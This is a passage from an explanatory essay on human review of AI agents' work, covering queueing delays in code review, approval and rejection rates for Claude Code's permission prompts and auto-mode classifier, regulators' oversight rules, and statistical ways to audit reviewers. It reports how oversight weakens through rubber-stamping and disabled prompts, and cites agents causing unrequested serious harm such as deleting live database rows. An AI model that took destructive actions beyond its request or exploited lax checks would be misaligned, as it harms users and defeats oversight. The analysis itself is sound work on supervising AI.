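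The formula behind the table takes only a few steps. Let *S* be the average time a review takes, ρ (rho) the share of the reviewer's time in use, and *W* the average time from a request's arrival to the end of its review. The average number of requests in her queue, including the one she is working on, equals the arrival rate times *W*. A new request has to wait for all of them, and each takes *S* on average. The arrival rate times *S* is ρ, so this wait comes to ρ*W*, and

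*W* = *S* + ρ*W*

Solving for *W* gives *S*/(1 − ρ), and subtracting the review time *S* leaves a wait of ρ*S*/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the wait rises sharply.

This is the simplest kind of queue, with one reviewer who takes requests in order and whose review times vary a lot. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, the waits would be half as long. Waits would also be shorter if several reviewers shared one queue. But in all these cases, waits climb steeply as reviewers near full capacity.

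The break-even rule for how much to check counts only the reviewer's own minutes, which is fair if she has time to spare. When her day is nearly full, each extra review also delays everything behind it in the queue. Going from 14 requests a day to 15 adds half an hour to her work and about 64 hours of waiting across all the requests that arrive in a day. An hour of waiting matters much less than an hour of work, because the author can get on with something else, but 64 hours of waiting may still outweigh her extra half hour.

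By the same arithmetic, a small cut in checking can save a lot of time. If the team stops sending her the safest fifth of its pull requests, she gets 12 a day instead of 15, and the average wait falls from 7.5 hours to 1.5.

She can shorten the wait almost as much by hurrying. If she spends 24 minutes on each review instead of 30, the wait for 15 requests a day falls to 72 minutes. This can happen without anyone deciding to lower the standard of review. A reviewer whose colleagues are waiting has a strong reason to approve the next change without comment, and skipped reviews and silent approvals grew fastest at the company He and colleagues studied.

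### Is review what holds back releases?

If review is a bottleneck, AI should increase how much code people write more than how much software they ship. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. The study compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table adds up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

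| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The last row leaves out agents that work on their own, because Demirer and colleagues couldn't isolate those agents' effect on releases. Leaving them out of every row lowers the other figures but still leaves a large gap, with commits up about 145%, pull requests 77% and releases 30%.

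Demirer and colleagues explain it with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reviewing and coordinating. They fitted the model to the autocomplete results and found that the two inputs are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where values below 1 mean that neither input can fully replace the other). At the fitted values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise the next stage's output by only about 59% if human effort at that stage stayed the same.

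But the data can't show that review is the cause. The model treats all the human effort at a stage as a single quantity, and Demirer and colleagues say they don't claim to have identified the actual production process. They also count pull requests when a developer opens them, so the fall from 17.3 times to 2.5 happens before colleagues review the code, and some of it may reflect wordier code. Review by colleagues could explain part of the drop from pull requests to releases, but so could testing or deciding what users want. The release schedule may also matter, because a team that publishes a new version every month will publish twelve a year however much code it writes.

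At He and colleagues' company, review did not limit output. Merged pull requests per engineer rose to 2.3 times the previous level because the company let more code through with less human review. A shortage of reviewers can reduce how much a firm ships, but it can also lead to longer waits for review or less checking, and counting releases would not reveal either effect. A better test would add reviewers to some teams and not others, then compare how much they shipped.

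### Prompts that people approve and plans that they reject

Claude Code's permission prompts appear during the work and far more often than code review, which usually comes at the end. Anthropic describes developers making dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. It reported earlier in 2026 that users accepted 93% of the prompts, and in August it reported 97%. It doesn't explain how it counted either figure, so the rise may not mean that people became more lenient.

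Many users turn off some or all of the approval prompts. By August, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips every prompt, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. As of June, almost half of active command-line users (49.5%) had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about a percentage point a week. Many of these rules let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything.

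The 97% approval rate therefore covers only the prompts that users had left switched on. People review a smaller share of the AI's work than the product's default settings would suggest, and a 3% rejection rate can't by itself show how carefully they read the prompts they approved.

The same users are much more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work. There are several plausible reasons for this difference.

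Users see plans less often than approval prompts, perhaps one plan at the start of a task and fifty prompts during it, so they are less likely to be tired or approving out of habit when they review a plan. A plan also interrupts them less, because they have just described the task and are still thinking about it.

A plan is also easier to judge than a single step. If the purchaser's agent proposes to contact every vendor with an open order, she can see at once that it misunderstood her, because she meant only vendors whose orders were late. If it instead asks to run a database command, which might be one step of the same plan, she can't easily tell whether it understood her.

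She may also reject a plan that contains no mistake. Reading it may make her realise that she wants the warehouse to get a copy too, or that she would rather start with the largest orders. Asking for changes at that point is easy because the agent hasn't done any work yet, while refusing a command halfway through may leave the job stuck. Many of the 39% could be changes of mind, which are useful even though they aren't corrections.

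The comparison is also subject to a selection effect. People probably request a plan when a task is large or vague, and plans for such tasks are more likely to need changes. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from asking users for approval less often. An experiment could isolate that effect by giving some users one plan for a whole task and others the same plan split into ten parts, each needing approval.

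### What changes with experience

In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people's use of Claude Code changes over time. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%, according to Blockchain News. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

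One interpretation is that people learn to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, instead of approving each action. That could be a better use of attention, since they choose when to look. But the higher interruption rate is weak evidence of closer supervision. Users who have switched off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by rejecting an action, so they have to interrupt it instead. They might interrupt more often and still stop fewer mistakes in total. Interrupting also comes too late for an action that takes a second and can't be undone, such as deleting a database.

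Trust may not fully explain the rise in automatic approval, either. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) points out that the product asked for manual approval by default, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never liked. People who dislike the agent's mistakes may also give up before their 750th session, which would leave a more trusting group.

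Some experienced users still check certain actions by hand. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, interviewed engineers at three of Anthropic's customers. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto works in auto mode, where a classifier replaces the prompts, but goes back to verifying each action himself when the agent touches live infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro reads every code review that the agent writes in his name before it goes out. A manager at the healthcare technology firm Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they aren't typical, but they sensibly keep human checks for actions that are hard to reverse or that affect someone else.

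Removing prompts can also shift the checking to code review. The Nuro engineer left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning that someone had to review. According to Vorwerck, Claude Code now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, and Anthropic reports that teams using auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. A firm that saves its developers a few hundred clicks a day may therefore lengthen the queue for its code reviewers.

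Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions included at least one action that the classifier refused. Vorwerck takes this as evidence that the classifier is "doing real work", but mistaken refusals of harmless actions could account for it. When Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of them. At that rate, about 10% of sessions with 26 actions would include a refusal even if the agent never tried anything dangerous.

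### Serious harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is the closest thing to a workplace measure of what approval prompts achieve. Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model scored each one from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and again for how explicitly the user had requested the action. "Serious" meant a severity of 7 or more, such as deleting rows from a live database. The gap also appeared at the other severity levels Anthropic tested.

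Its biggest weakness is that both percentages count only sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each caused serious harm. If the systems flagged all 63 plus enough harmless sessions to total 1,000 with manual approval and 2,625 in auto mode, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. Auto mode sessions may well trigger more false alarms, because the agent does more before it stops. The bias could also run the other way, and the published figures aren't enough to tell.

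Another problem is that grading by a model could make auto mode look safer than it is. The classifier in auto mode is also a model, and if the grader has similar blind spots, it will miss some of the harmful actions the classifier let through. Having people grade a few hundred sessions, without knowing which mode each came from, would show how serious this is.

Users also chose their own mode, and some keep manual approval for their most sensitive work, as the Gusto engineer does for live infrastructure. Anthropic could have avoided this selection problem by first switching the default for a random half of its users and comparing all sessions from both halves. The existing comparison provides no evidence that manual approval protects people better, which fits the 13.6% hit rate of Anthropic's paid testers, but it can't show how much harm auto mode prevents.

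### Agents that stop within ten steps

Software developers adopted agents early, and other organisations often supervise theirs more closely. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had built 86 agent systems in use or on trial, most often in technology, finance and corporate services. In 68% of these systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Interviews with 20 teams for the same paper found that organisations deliberately limited what their agents could do to keep them under control. Even when outsiders used an agent, an expert usually made the final check of its output.

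Most of these systems can wait for a reviewer. Two thirds of the builders who answered the question accepted response times of minutes or more, and 15 of the 20 teams had agents that could work in the background. Some processed requests in overnight batches. If an agent prepares insurance requests overnight for a clinic to check in the morning, an hour's wait for review does little harm, so the clinic can keep its reviewers busier than a software team could.

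The survey also found that 74% of the systems depended mainly on people to evaluate them. Builders use these evaluations to judge whether an agent works well and may look at only a sample of its outputs, so the figure doesn't mean that someone checks 74% of the work. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and could skip questions. They answered from July to October 2025, so the ten-step figure may already be too low for newer agents.

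*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on test questions. In the median run, the error that led to the failure occurred 18% of the way through, and it typically took another two thirds of the run to show in the result. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents rarely acted on it. This is a good reason to stop agents early, since a person who stopped the run partway could often have found that evidence if she knew where in the log to look.

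## What regulators ask for and what organisations report doing

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, builders chose to make most of the agents stop for a person within ten steps. Organisations have less freedom when the law gives someone a right to a human decision. But Singapore's framework for AI agents, the UK's data protection law and the EU's AI Act do not set a general frequency for human checks, such as one output in ten or one audit a month. Regulators describe which decisions need a person and what that person must be able to do, and mostly leave organisations to decide how often to check.

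### Singapore's "significant checkpoints"

IMDA published its framework in January 2026 and updated it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. The framework is guidance, so firms are not legally required to follow it. Under the heading "Make humans meaningfully accountable", IMDA asks organisations to define "significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval", and suggests four kinds.

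High-stakes actions include editing sensitive data and making final decisions in healthcare or law. Irreversible actions include permanently deleting data, making payments and sending communications. Atypical behaviour includes an agent opening a database outside its job or picking a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users can also set their own boundaries, such as requiring approval for purchases above a certain amount.

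Read literally, this list would require the purchaser to approve all thousand of her emails, because she can't unsend them. A reminder about a late order and a payment to the wrong account are both irreversible, but only the payment is likely to do much harm. IMDA offers the list as examples, so she could reasonably treat irreversibility as a reason to check more carefully how much harm an action could do, instead of requiring approval for every irreversible action.

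Atypical behaviour is harder to turn into a rule because software has to detect it first. IMDA recommends automated alerts for such behaviour. It also recommends blocking an action when the person who should approve it can't be reached. Alerts will miss errors that look normal, such as a wrong delivery date in an ordinary email.

IMDA also advises that approval requests should be short and clear, and should show the risk or a confidence score instead of a long log. For high-risk actions, the reviewer may have to write a justification before approving or rejecting the request. Tencent's CodeBuddy explains complicated commands in plain language, for example by telling the user that a backup will read the database but not change it.

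How long an approval lasts also affects how much people check. In CodeBuddy, permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project, so a single decision may cover hundreds of later actions. To reduce the risk, CodeBuddy asks again if a later command matches an approved pattern but looks suspicious.

### Checking the reviewers

The May update added two indicators for auditing human oversight: the "human override rate" and reviewers' response time. IMDA warns that a low override rate "may signal rubber-stamping behaviours" and that a shorter response time "may signal automation bias or review fatigue". It also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'. IMDA gives no threshold for any of these. Neither a low override rate nor a short response time is proof of poor review, since experts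 also respond quickly.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, gives more detailed advice in an audit toolkit, *Human review*. A new body took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The ICO expects organisations to log every decision that a reviewer overrides, with the reasons, and to give reviewers a manageable caseload. It also suggests "mystery shopping", a practice close to seeding errors, in which the organisation gives reviewers deliberately misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful.

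Under the toolkit, organisations testing an AI system's accuracy should document their own sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and acceptable error. The toolkit sets no sample size itself. This seems better than a universal number, since a sample that suits password resets would be far too small for payments. It is also better than leaving these choices undocumented, because a firm without a written target can defend almost any amount of checking afterwards.

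### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context of use.

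The duty to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias applies in particular to systems whose recommendations people act on. The requirement is modest, because knowing about a weakness doesn't remove it. Dissanayake and colleagues warned their programmers about the limits of the automatic tests, but most of the silent defects still got through.

The article sets no frequency for checks, with one partial exception. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law can exempt police, migration and border authorities. This is a review share of 1, with at least two reviewers per match. If two reviewers each catch half of the false matches and their misses are independent, together they catch three quarters. They catch fewer if the same resemblance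 tends to fool them both.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. It is therefore too early to know how strictly authorities will interpret "effectively".

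An older EU rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already covers some of the same decisions. It restricts decisions about a person that are made without meaningful human involvement, according to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026). The UK inherited this rule and has since rewritten it.

### When a human check counts in UK law

Under Article 22A of the UK GDPR, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The test matters for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, such as refusing a loan, a benefit or a job. When applying the test, the organisation must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

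The ICO explained the test in draft guidance in March 2026. According to one chapter, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point where she can still affect the outcome
- have the ability to influence it
- have the authority and discretion to change it
- understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

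An organisation that wants to call its AI-assisted decisions about people human-made has to review every one before it takes effect. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) states that "ad hoc spot-checking isn't sufficient" because the decisions that nobody checks have no human involvement.

Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026) explains that the Act gave organisations more freedom to automate decisions if they provide safeguards. They must tell people about the decision, let them put their side and contest the outcome, and give them access to human intervention. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive information such as health data.

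For a significant decision, then, an organisation can either review every case properly or automate the decision and provide the safeguards. If it checks one case in ten, the other nine are still automated decisions. This choice resembles Deming's all-or-none rule, but it applies here because each person has a separate claim.

Sampling is still useful for finding faults in the system. Another chapter, the ICO's *What else do we need to consider?* (2026), suggests manually reviewing a sample of automated decisions for bias, but warns that monitoring a system's accuracy doesn't count as human intervention.

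To monitor reviewers, the draft asks for a record of how the human was involved in each decision. The regulator was firmer in 2019. According to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019), organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they assessed its output. Those reviewers' decisions may legally count as solely automated. Reviewers who often agree because the system is reliable should not be flagged if their notes show that they assessed its output.

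The ICO's guidance on automated decisions was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* gave summer as the expected date for the final version. The ICO later gave the date as winter 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still describes the guidance as "forthcoming". A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027.

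### Rejected at a glance

The ICO learned how the test works in recruitment when it spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Many used tools that score applicants on written answers or skills tests. Most of these employers believed the tools only supported their decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and chose who advanced.

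The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes an employer whose tool marks each candidate green, amber or red. The hiring manager can open every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores. But she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she "rubber-stamped" the red candidates' rejections, so those rejections are solely automated decisions.

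Suppose 200 people apply, and the tool marks 30 green, 50 amber and 120 red. The manager reads the answers of all 30 greens and 20 of the ambers, then clicks "reject" on the other 150. The software records a human decision on all 200 candidates, so the review share looks like 100%, but she has considered only 25% of the candidates and none of the reds. An employer could discover this by comparing review times for each colour, but not from the average time per candidate.

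Her behaviour is understandable because she needs a few good people to interview, and the tool shows her where to find them. She also never learns which of the candidates marked red would have done well, so she doesn't see in her daily work that the scores are sometimes wrong.

The ICO expects employers either to consider each candidate properly or to apply the safeguards for automated decisions. It also wrote to 16 organisations, which promised to improve, according to National Technology News' *ICO warns businesses over use of automated hiring tools*. The one interval it set is for bias reviews, which Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment* lists as monthly among the regulator's expectations. Those reviews check the results for unfair patterns, but a fair overall pattern wouldn't show that anyone had read a particular candidate's answers.

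### How Dayos sorts its tickets

Organisations that must choose for themselves how often to check AI work often start with risk tiers. The clearest example in IMDA's framework comes from Dayos, which sells AI agents for business software and uses one to handle its own IT requests. The agent reads each ticket, rates its urgency and complexity, and either resolves it or passes it to a person.

Before launch, Dayos scored every type of ticket on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the scores to sort the ticket types into three tiers.

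| Tier | Share of tickets | Examples | Severity and reversibility | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Low, fully reversible | None by an engineer before the action; "biweekly" audit of a sample |
| 2 | 30% | Corrections to data mappings, failed connections between systems | Moderate, partly reversible | An engineer approves the fix |
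| 3 | 10% | Software releases, security changes, changes to permissions | High, hard to reverse | The agent doesn't act; people do the work |

Out of 1,000 tickets, the agent therefore resolves 600 without an engineer, proposes a fix for 300 and leaves 100 alone. Engineers approve the fix for a third of the 900 tickets it works on.

In Tier 1, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who sent the ticket accepts it or objects. This check takes little effort, and the employee knows what she asked for. She can tell whether her new password works, but she is the wrong person to judge whether she should have access to the payroll files. The check also won't catch an impostor who asks for a password reset, because the impostor will confirm that it worked.

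The audits are meant to catch such mistakes. "Biweekly" presumably means every two weeks, so a new fault could go unnoticed for that long even if the next audit catches it. IMDA doesn't report how many tickets the auditor reads, which matters as much as the interval. If the agent handled 300 Tier 1 tickets between audits and got 6 wrong, a random sample of 30 would include none of the 6 about half the time.

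Dayos accepts this delay because every Tier 1 action is reversible. That is a good principle, but reversing an action doesn't always reverse its effects. Dayos can withdraw access from the wrong person in seconds, but that person will still know what they have already read.

Tier 2 is the familiar arrangement in which a person approves an action before the agent takes it. The agent checks logs, finds the probable cause and writes a summary with a proposed fix. Nothing runs until a qualified engineer approves it. Because the engineer starts from the agent's diagnosis, she may overlook a cause the agent didn't consider.

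Dayos could have asked for an engineer's approval in Tier 3 as well, but it decided that the agent's work there was too risky even with a check. This makes sense if reviewers miss some errors and one missed error could take down a live system. In that case, it is better not to delegate the task than to check it more.

The three questions leave out how often the agent is wrong. Under the break-even rule, a moderately harmful error that occurs in one ticket in five may deserve more checking than a serious one that occurs in one in ten thousand. IMDA's list of risk factors covers likelihood as well as impact, and task complexity and the agent's autonomy are among the factors that raise likelihood. Dayos may have had no error rates before launch, but it could now add them using its audits and the fixes that engineers reject.

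Sorting tickets into tiers can also go wrong. Access requests are in Tier 1 and changes to permissions are in Tier 3, but one can easily lead to the other. The agent helps decide where a ticket belongs, so a serious request with a harmless description might never reach an engineer. The audits do cover the agent's reasons for classifying a ticket, which is probably their most valuable part.

### Review at fixed points

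OCBC, a Singapore bank, gives its agents much less freedom. Its private banking subsidiary uses them to draft "source of wealth" memos, which explain how a client came by their money. The agents read tax filings, company reports, property documents and dividend statements, then write a draft following the bank's guidelines. They can't start work by themselves or decide whether to accept a client.

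People review the work at critical decision points, including after the agents assess the income and financial documents. Designated reviewers also approve the final memo. The earlier check matters because a misread income figure would affect everything the agents write afterwards, and the error might not be obvious in the final memo.

Dayos varies the check with the type of ticket, while OCBC reviews every memo at the same stages. The difference suits their work, because a password reset and a software release carry very different risks, whereas any client's memo could contain a mistake that matters to the bank's compliance team. OCBC's arrangement also takes more attention per case, which is practical for a bank serving a private client but not for an IT desk handling a forgotten password.

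Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a third approach for its payroll agent. Once a month the human resources director authorises the whole payroll run, specifying which records the agent may use, the rules for expenses and the maximum total payment. Secure hardware then blocks anything outside those limits. The limits would stop a payment ten times too large, but they might not stop the agent from swapping two employees' salaries, because the total would stay the same.

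### What case reports can show

These accounts are good evidence that an arrangement is workable. A company can run an IT desk where engineers approve only 30% of tickets, and a bank can add a human check midway through an agent's task. But the accounts offer little evidence that the arrangement catches errors or involves the right amount of checking.

Dayos reports that it replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year in licence fees. That saving does not depend on how many mistakes the agent makes. IMDA's account gives no error rate for any tier and does not report how many fixes engineers rejected. The OCBC account has no figures for errors or review times.

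There is also no comparison group. Dayos could have required approval for a random half of its Tier 1 tickets for a month, then compared the errors and the engineers' time with the other half. Without a comparison like that, nobody can tell whether 60% is too much automation or too little. The companies volunteered their stories, and some sell the products they describe, so failures are probably missing.

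The recruitment findings give a more specific reason for caution. Employers told the ICO that hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. This was true but incomplete, and the ICO learned that some low-scoring applications were rejected unread only when it asked how managers treated them. X0PA, which sells recruitment software and also appears in IMDA's framework, describes human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection. An outsider would also need to know whether its customers' recruiters read the low-ranked applications at shortlisting. The ICO's evidence has limits too, since 30 employers are not a random sample and it doesn't report how many applications were rejected unread.

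Several companies expect to check less as their agents improve, but none gives a figure that would trigger the change. Dayos will reconsider some Tier 3 actions once better safeguards have proved effective. Stability Solutions, a data company, has employees vet every outside message before it reaches a public-facing agent, and expects this to become unnecessary as the agent becomes safer and more reliable. Neither company explains how it will judge when these conditions are met.

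### A considered decision and a cost-effective one

If reading one candidate's answers takes five minutes, the manager at the employer with 120 red candidates would need ten hours to read them all. If 2% of the reds are good candidates with the wrong score, and the manager would recognise 70% of those, the reading would find one or two people. That is about six hours of the manager's time for each person found. The employer already has 30 greens waiting, so it may well decide that the reading isn't worth the time.

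A rejected candidate may lose a job over a faulty score, but the employer's calculation leaves out that loss because it falls on someone else. Including it would favour more checking, but still wouldn't capture the legal reason for the check. Under the UK test, candidates whose low scores were correct have the same claim to a considered decision as those whose scores were wrong. The law can therefore require a check that never changes an outcome, even though such a check has no economic value.

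The employer can avoid the ten hours by automating the rejections openly and reviewing only those that candidates contest. If ten candidates ask for a review, the reading takes 50 minutes. This might serve candidates better, because a manager who reads ten contested cases will probably give each more thought than one who has to read 120 likely rejections. But it works only if candidates know that a tool rejected them and think it worth objecting. Those who object may also not be the ones who were scored wrongly. The ICO doesn't compare the two approaches, so it is unclear which corrects more mistakes.

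Organisations can also have an economic reason to make checks that this part of the law doesn't require. Article 22A doesn't require anyone to check the deletion of a company's database or an email giving a vendor the wrong delivery date, because neither is a significant decision about a person. The purchaser can decide how many emails to read based on their costs and error rates, and read fewer if she rarely finds a mistake. But a hiring manager who rarely disagrees with a red score can't stop reading the answers for that reason and still claim the rejections as her own decisions.

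## What a rejection rate can and cannot show

Suppose the purchaser reviews a thousand of her agent's drafts and rejects 29, a rejection rate (*r*) of 2.9%. One manager concludes from this rate that the agent is good enough to check less often, while another concludes that the purchaser has stopped reading the drafts.

Firms get conflicting advice about whether a low rejection rate justifies fewer checks. Viktor, which sells an "AI employee", recommends moving a task from full review to spot checks after ten runs without a correction. Proqtor, in a guide to giving agents more autonomy, treats a high approval rate as part of the evidence for removing approval steps. But the software vendor Kovrr warns that "A Zero Override Rate Is a Finding", and Anthropic took its users' 97% approval rate as a sign that many were approving by reflex.

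The manager who wants fewer checks has a reasonable case. The purchaser knows the orders, and her rejections come from real work and take no extra effort to count. If she catches most errors, a low rejection rate means the drafts contain few errors. At two minutes a draft, she already spends more than an hour checking for each draft she rejects.

The suspicious manager has a reasonable case too. Nobody thinks the agent is perfect, and people in experiments often missed half or more of the errors. Approving a draft is also quicker than rejecting it, and a reviewer may never hear about an error she missed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, suggests comparing the override rate with the machine's measured error rate, and holds that someone who never overrides an imperfect machine isn't reviewing its work.

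### Two reviewers with the same rejection rate

The purchaser's rejection rate is the sum of the wrong drafts she catches, *qh*, and the correct ones she mistakes for wrong, (1 − *q*)*a*:

*r* = *qh* + (1 − *q*)*a*

Very different values can produce the same *r*, as the table shows for a thousand drafts.

| | Weak agent, inattentive reviewer | Good agent, attentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate, *q* | 10% | 2% |
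| Hit rate, *h* | 20% | 95% |
| False rejection rate, *a* | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong drafts caught | 20 | 19 |
| Correct drafts rejected | 9 | 10 |
| Rejection rate, *r* | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Escaped errors | 80 | 1 |

Errors escape in 8% of drafts with the inattentive reviewer and 0.1% with the attentive one. Each manager could be describing one of these columns correctly, and *r* can't show which. Ten runs in a row without a rejection wouldn't distinguish the two cases either, because the chance of that is 75% in both columns.

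The rejection rate does set some limits. If *a* is 1%, then *q* must be at least 1.9%, the value if the reviewer catches every error. And if an audit shows that 10% of the drafts were wrong, the purchaser caught at most 29 of the 100 errors, even if all her rejections were right. This is why the comparison in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* is useful, though it needs enough reviews. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors has a 45% chance of finding none in 50 outputs, and about a one in 3,000 chance of finding none in 500.

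Confirmed rejections can also show whether the current check is worth the time it takes. The break-even rule depends on *qh*, the share of all outputs that are wrong and caught by the reviewer, which is about 2% in both columns. If each caught error saves 100 minutes, the purchaser spends 2,000 minutes reading and saves about 2,000 minutes with either agent.

But the two cases call for different decisions. Raising her hit rate to 80% would catch another 60 errors with the weak agent, but at most one more with the good agent. So a low rejection rate is decent evidence that a check achieves little, but it doesn't show how much a better check would achieve.

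### High rejection rates

A high rate is just as ambiguous. Suppose the purchaser rejects about 20% of the agent's drafts and catches 95% of the wrong ones. The agent may be poor, with 20% of its drafts wrong. Or only 2% may be wrong, and she may also be rejecting 18% of the correct ones because she prefers her own phrasing. Out of every 1,000 drafts, about 190 rejections would be justified in the first case and only 19 in the second.

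A colleague could tell the poor agent from the fussy reviewer by rechecking a few dozen rejected drafts. Kovrr calls the share of rejections that were right "override accuracy". It would be 96% with the poor agent and 10% with the fussy reviewer. But this measure helps little when the rejection rate is low. It covers only rejected drafts, so in the earlier table it is similar for the inattentive reviewer (69%) and the attentive one (66%).

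Unclear instructions can also produce a high rejection rate. If the purchaser wants the warehouse copied in but never told the agent, she may reject every draft for leaving the warehouse out. Her rejections are justified, but changing the agent's instructions would help more than changing the agent. A short reason for each rejection would show this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends requiring reasons for agreement as well, so that approving isn't easier than rejecting.

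A high rejection rate sometimes means the firm is good at choosing which outputs to check. When the purchaser read only the 100 drafts to vendors with no primary address, 41% were wrong, and she would reject about a third. That rejection rate is far higher than when she read everything, though the agent hasn't changed.

### Auditing what the reviewer approved

The most direct way to find missed errors is to have an expert recheck a random sample of approved outputs. In the earlier table, the purchaser approves 971 drafts whether or not she is attentive. About 8.2% of them are wrong if she is inattentive, and 0.1% if she is attentive. A sample of 100 would probably contain about eight errors in the first case and none in the second, so even a small audit can distinguish the two cases.

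If the expert finds eight errors, the firm can estimate that about 80 escaped. The reviewer caught 20, so her estimated hit rate is 20%. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be from 12% to 33%, but even 33% would show that something is wrong.

An expert also misses errors, so audits tend to underestimate how many got past the first reviewer. She may look less closely if she knows that a colleague has already approved the drafts. The firm can reduce this problem by mixing in some rejected drafts and hiding the first reviewer's decisions.

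### A blind second review

Hiding the verdict also makes it possible to estimate *h* when neither reviewer is an expert. Suppose a colleague reads the same thousand drafts without knowing what the purchaser decided, and they settle any disagreements afterwards. The purchaser caught 20 errors and the colleague caught 50, including 10 that the purchaser also caught. The colleague's 50 are a sample of all the errors, and the purchaser caught 20% of them. If her 20 catches were also 20% of all the errors, there were about 100 in total. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

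The method assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a finding by Knight and Leveson that teams of programmers make related mistakes even when they work separately. If the purchaser and her colleague both tend to notice the obvious errors, they might have 18 catches in common instead of 10. The purchaser's hit rate would then appear to be 36%, and the estimated total would fall from 100 errors to 56.

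Anthropic's test of permission prompts provides a check on this method, because Anthropic knew that the test contained 1,053 dangerous commands. Its classifier blocked 937 of them, the human testers blocked 143, and both blocked the same 137. Based on this overlap, the method estimates a total of 978 dangerous commands. It puts the testers' hit rate at 14.6%, slightly above the true 13.6%, but the classifier's at 96%, when the true rate was 89%.

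Counting how often two reviewers agree would be misleading. Two inattentive reviewers like the one in the table would agree on 95% of drafts because they both approve nearly everything, and two attentive ones would agree on 98%. Future AGI's *Human in the Loop AI* recommends measuring agreement with kappa, which is 0 if reviewers agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 if they always agree. If their mistakes are independent, the inattentive pair scores about 0.12 and the attentive pair 0.62. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, since both can miss the same errors.

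Both reviewers can see the AI's answer, which can lead them to miss the same errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that people form their own judgement before they see the machine's. For example, a second reviewer could work out the new delivery date from the vendor's message before opening the draft. This is practical for a date but much less so for a ten-page report.

### Defects that surface later

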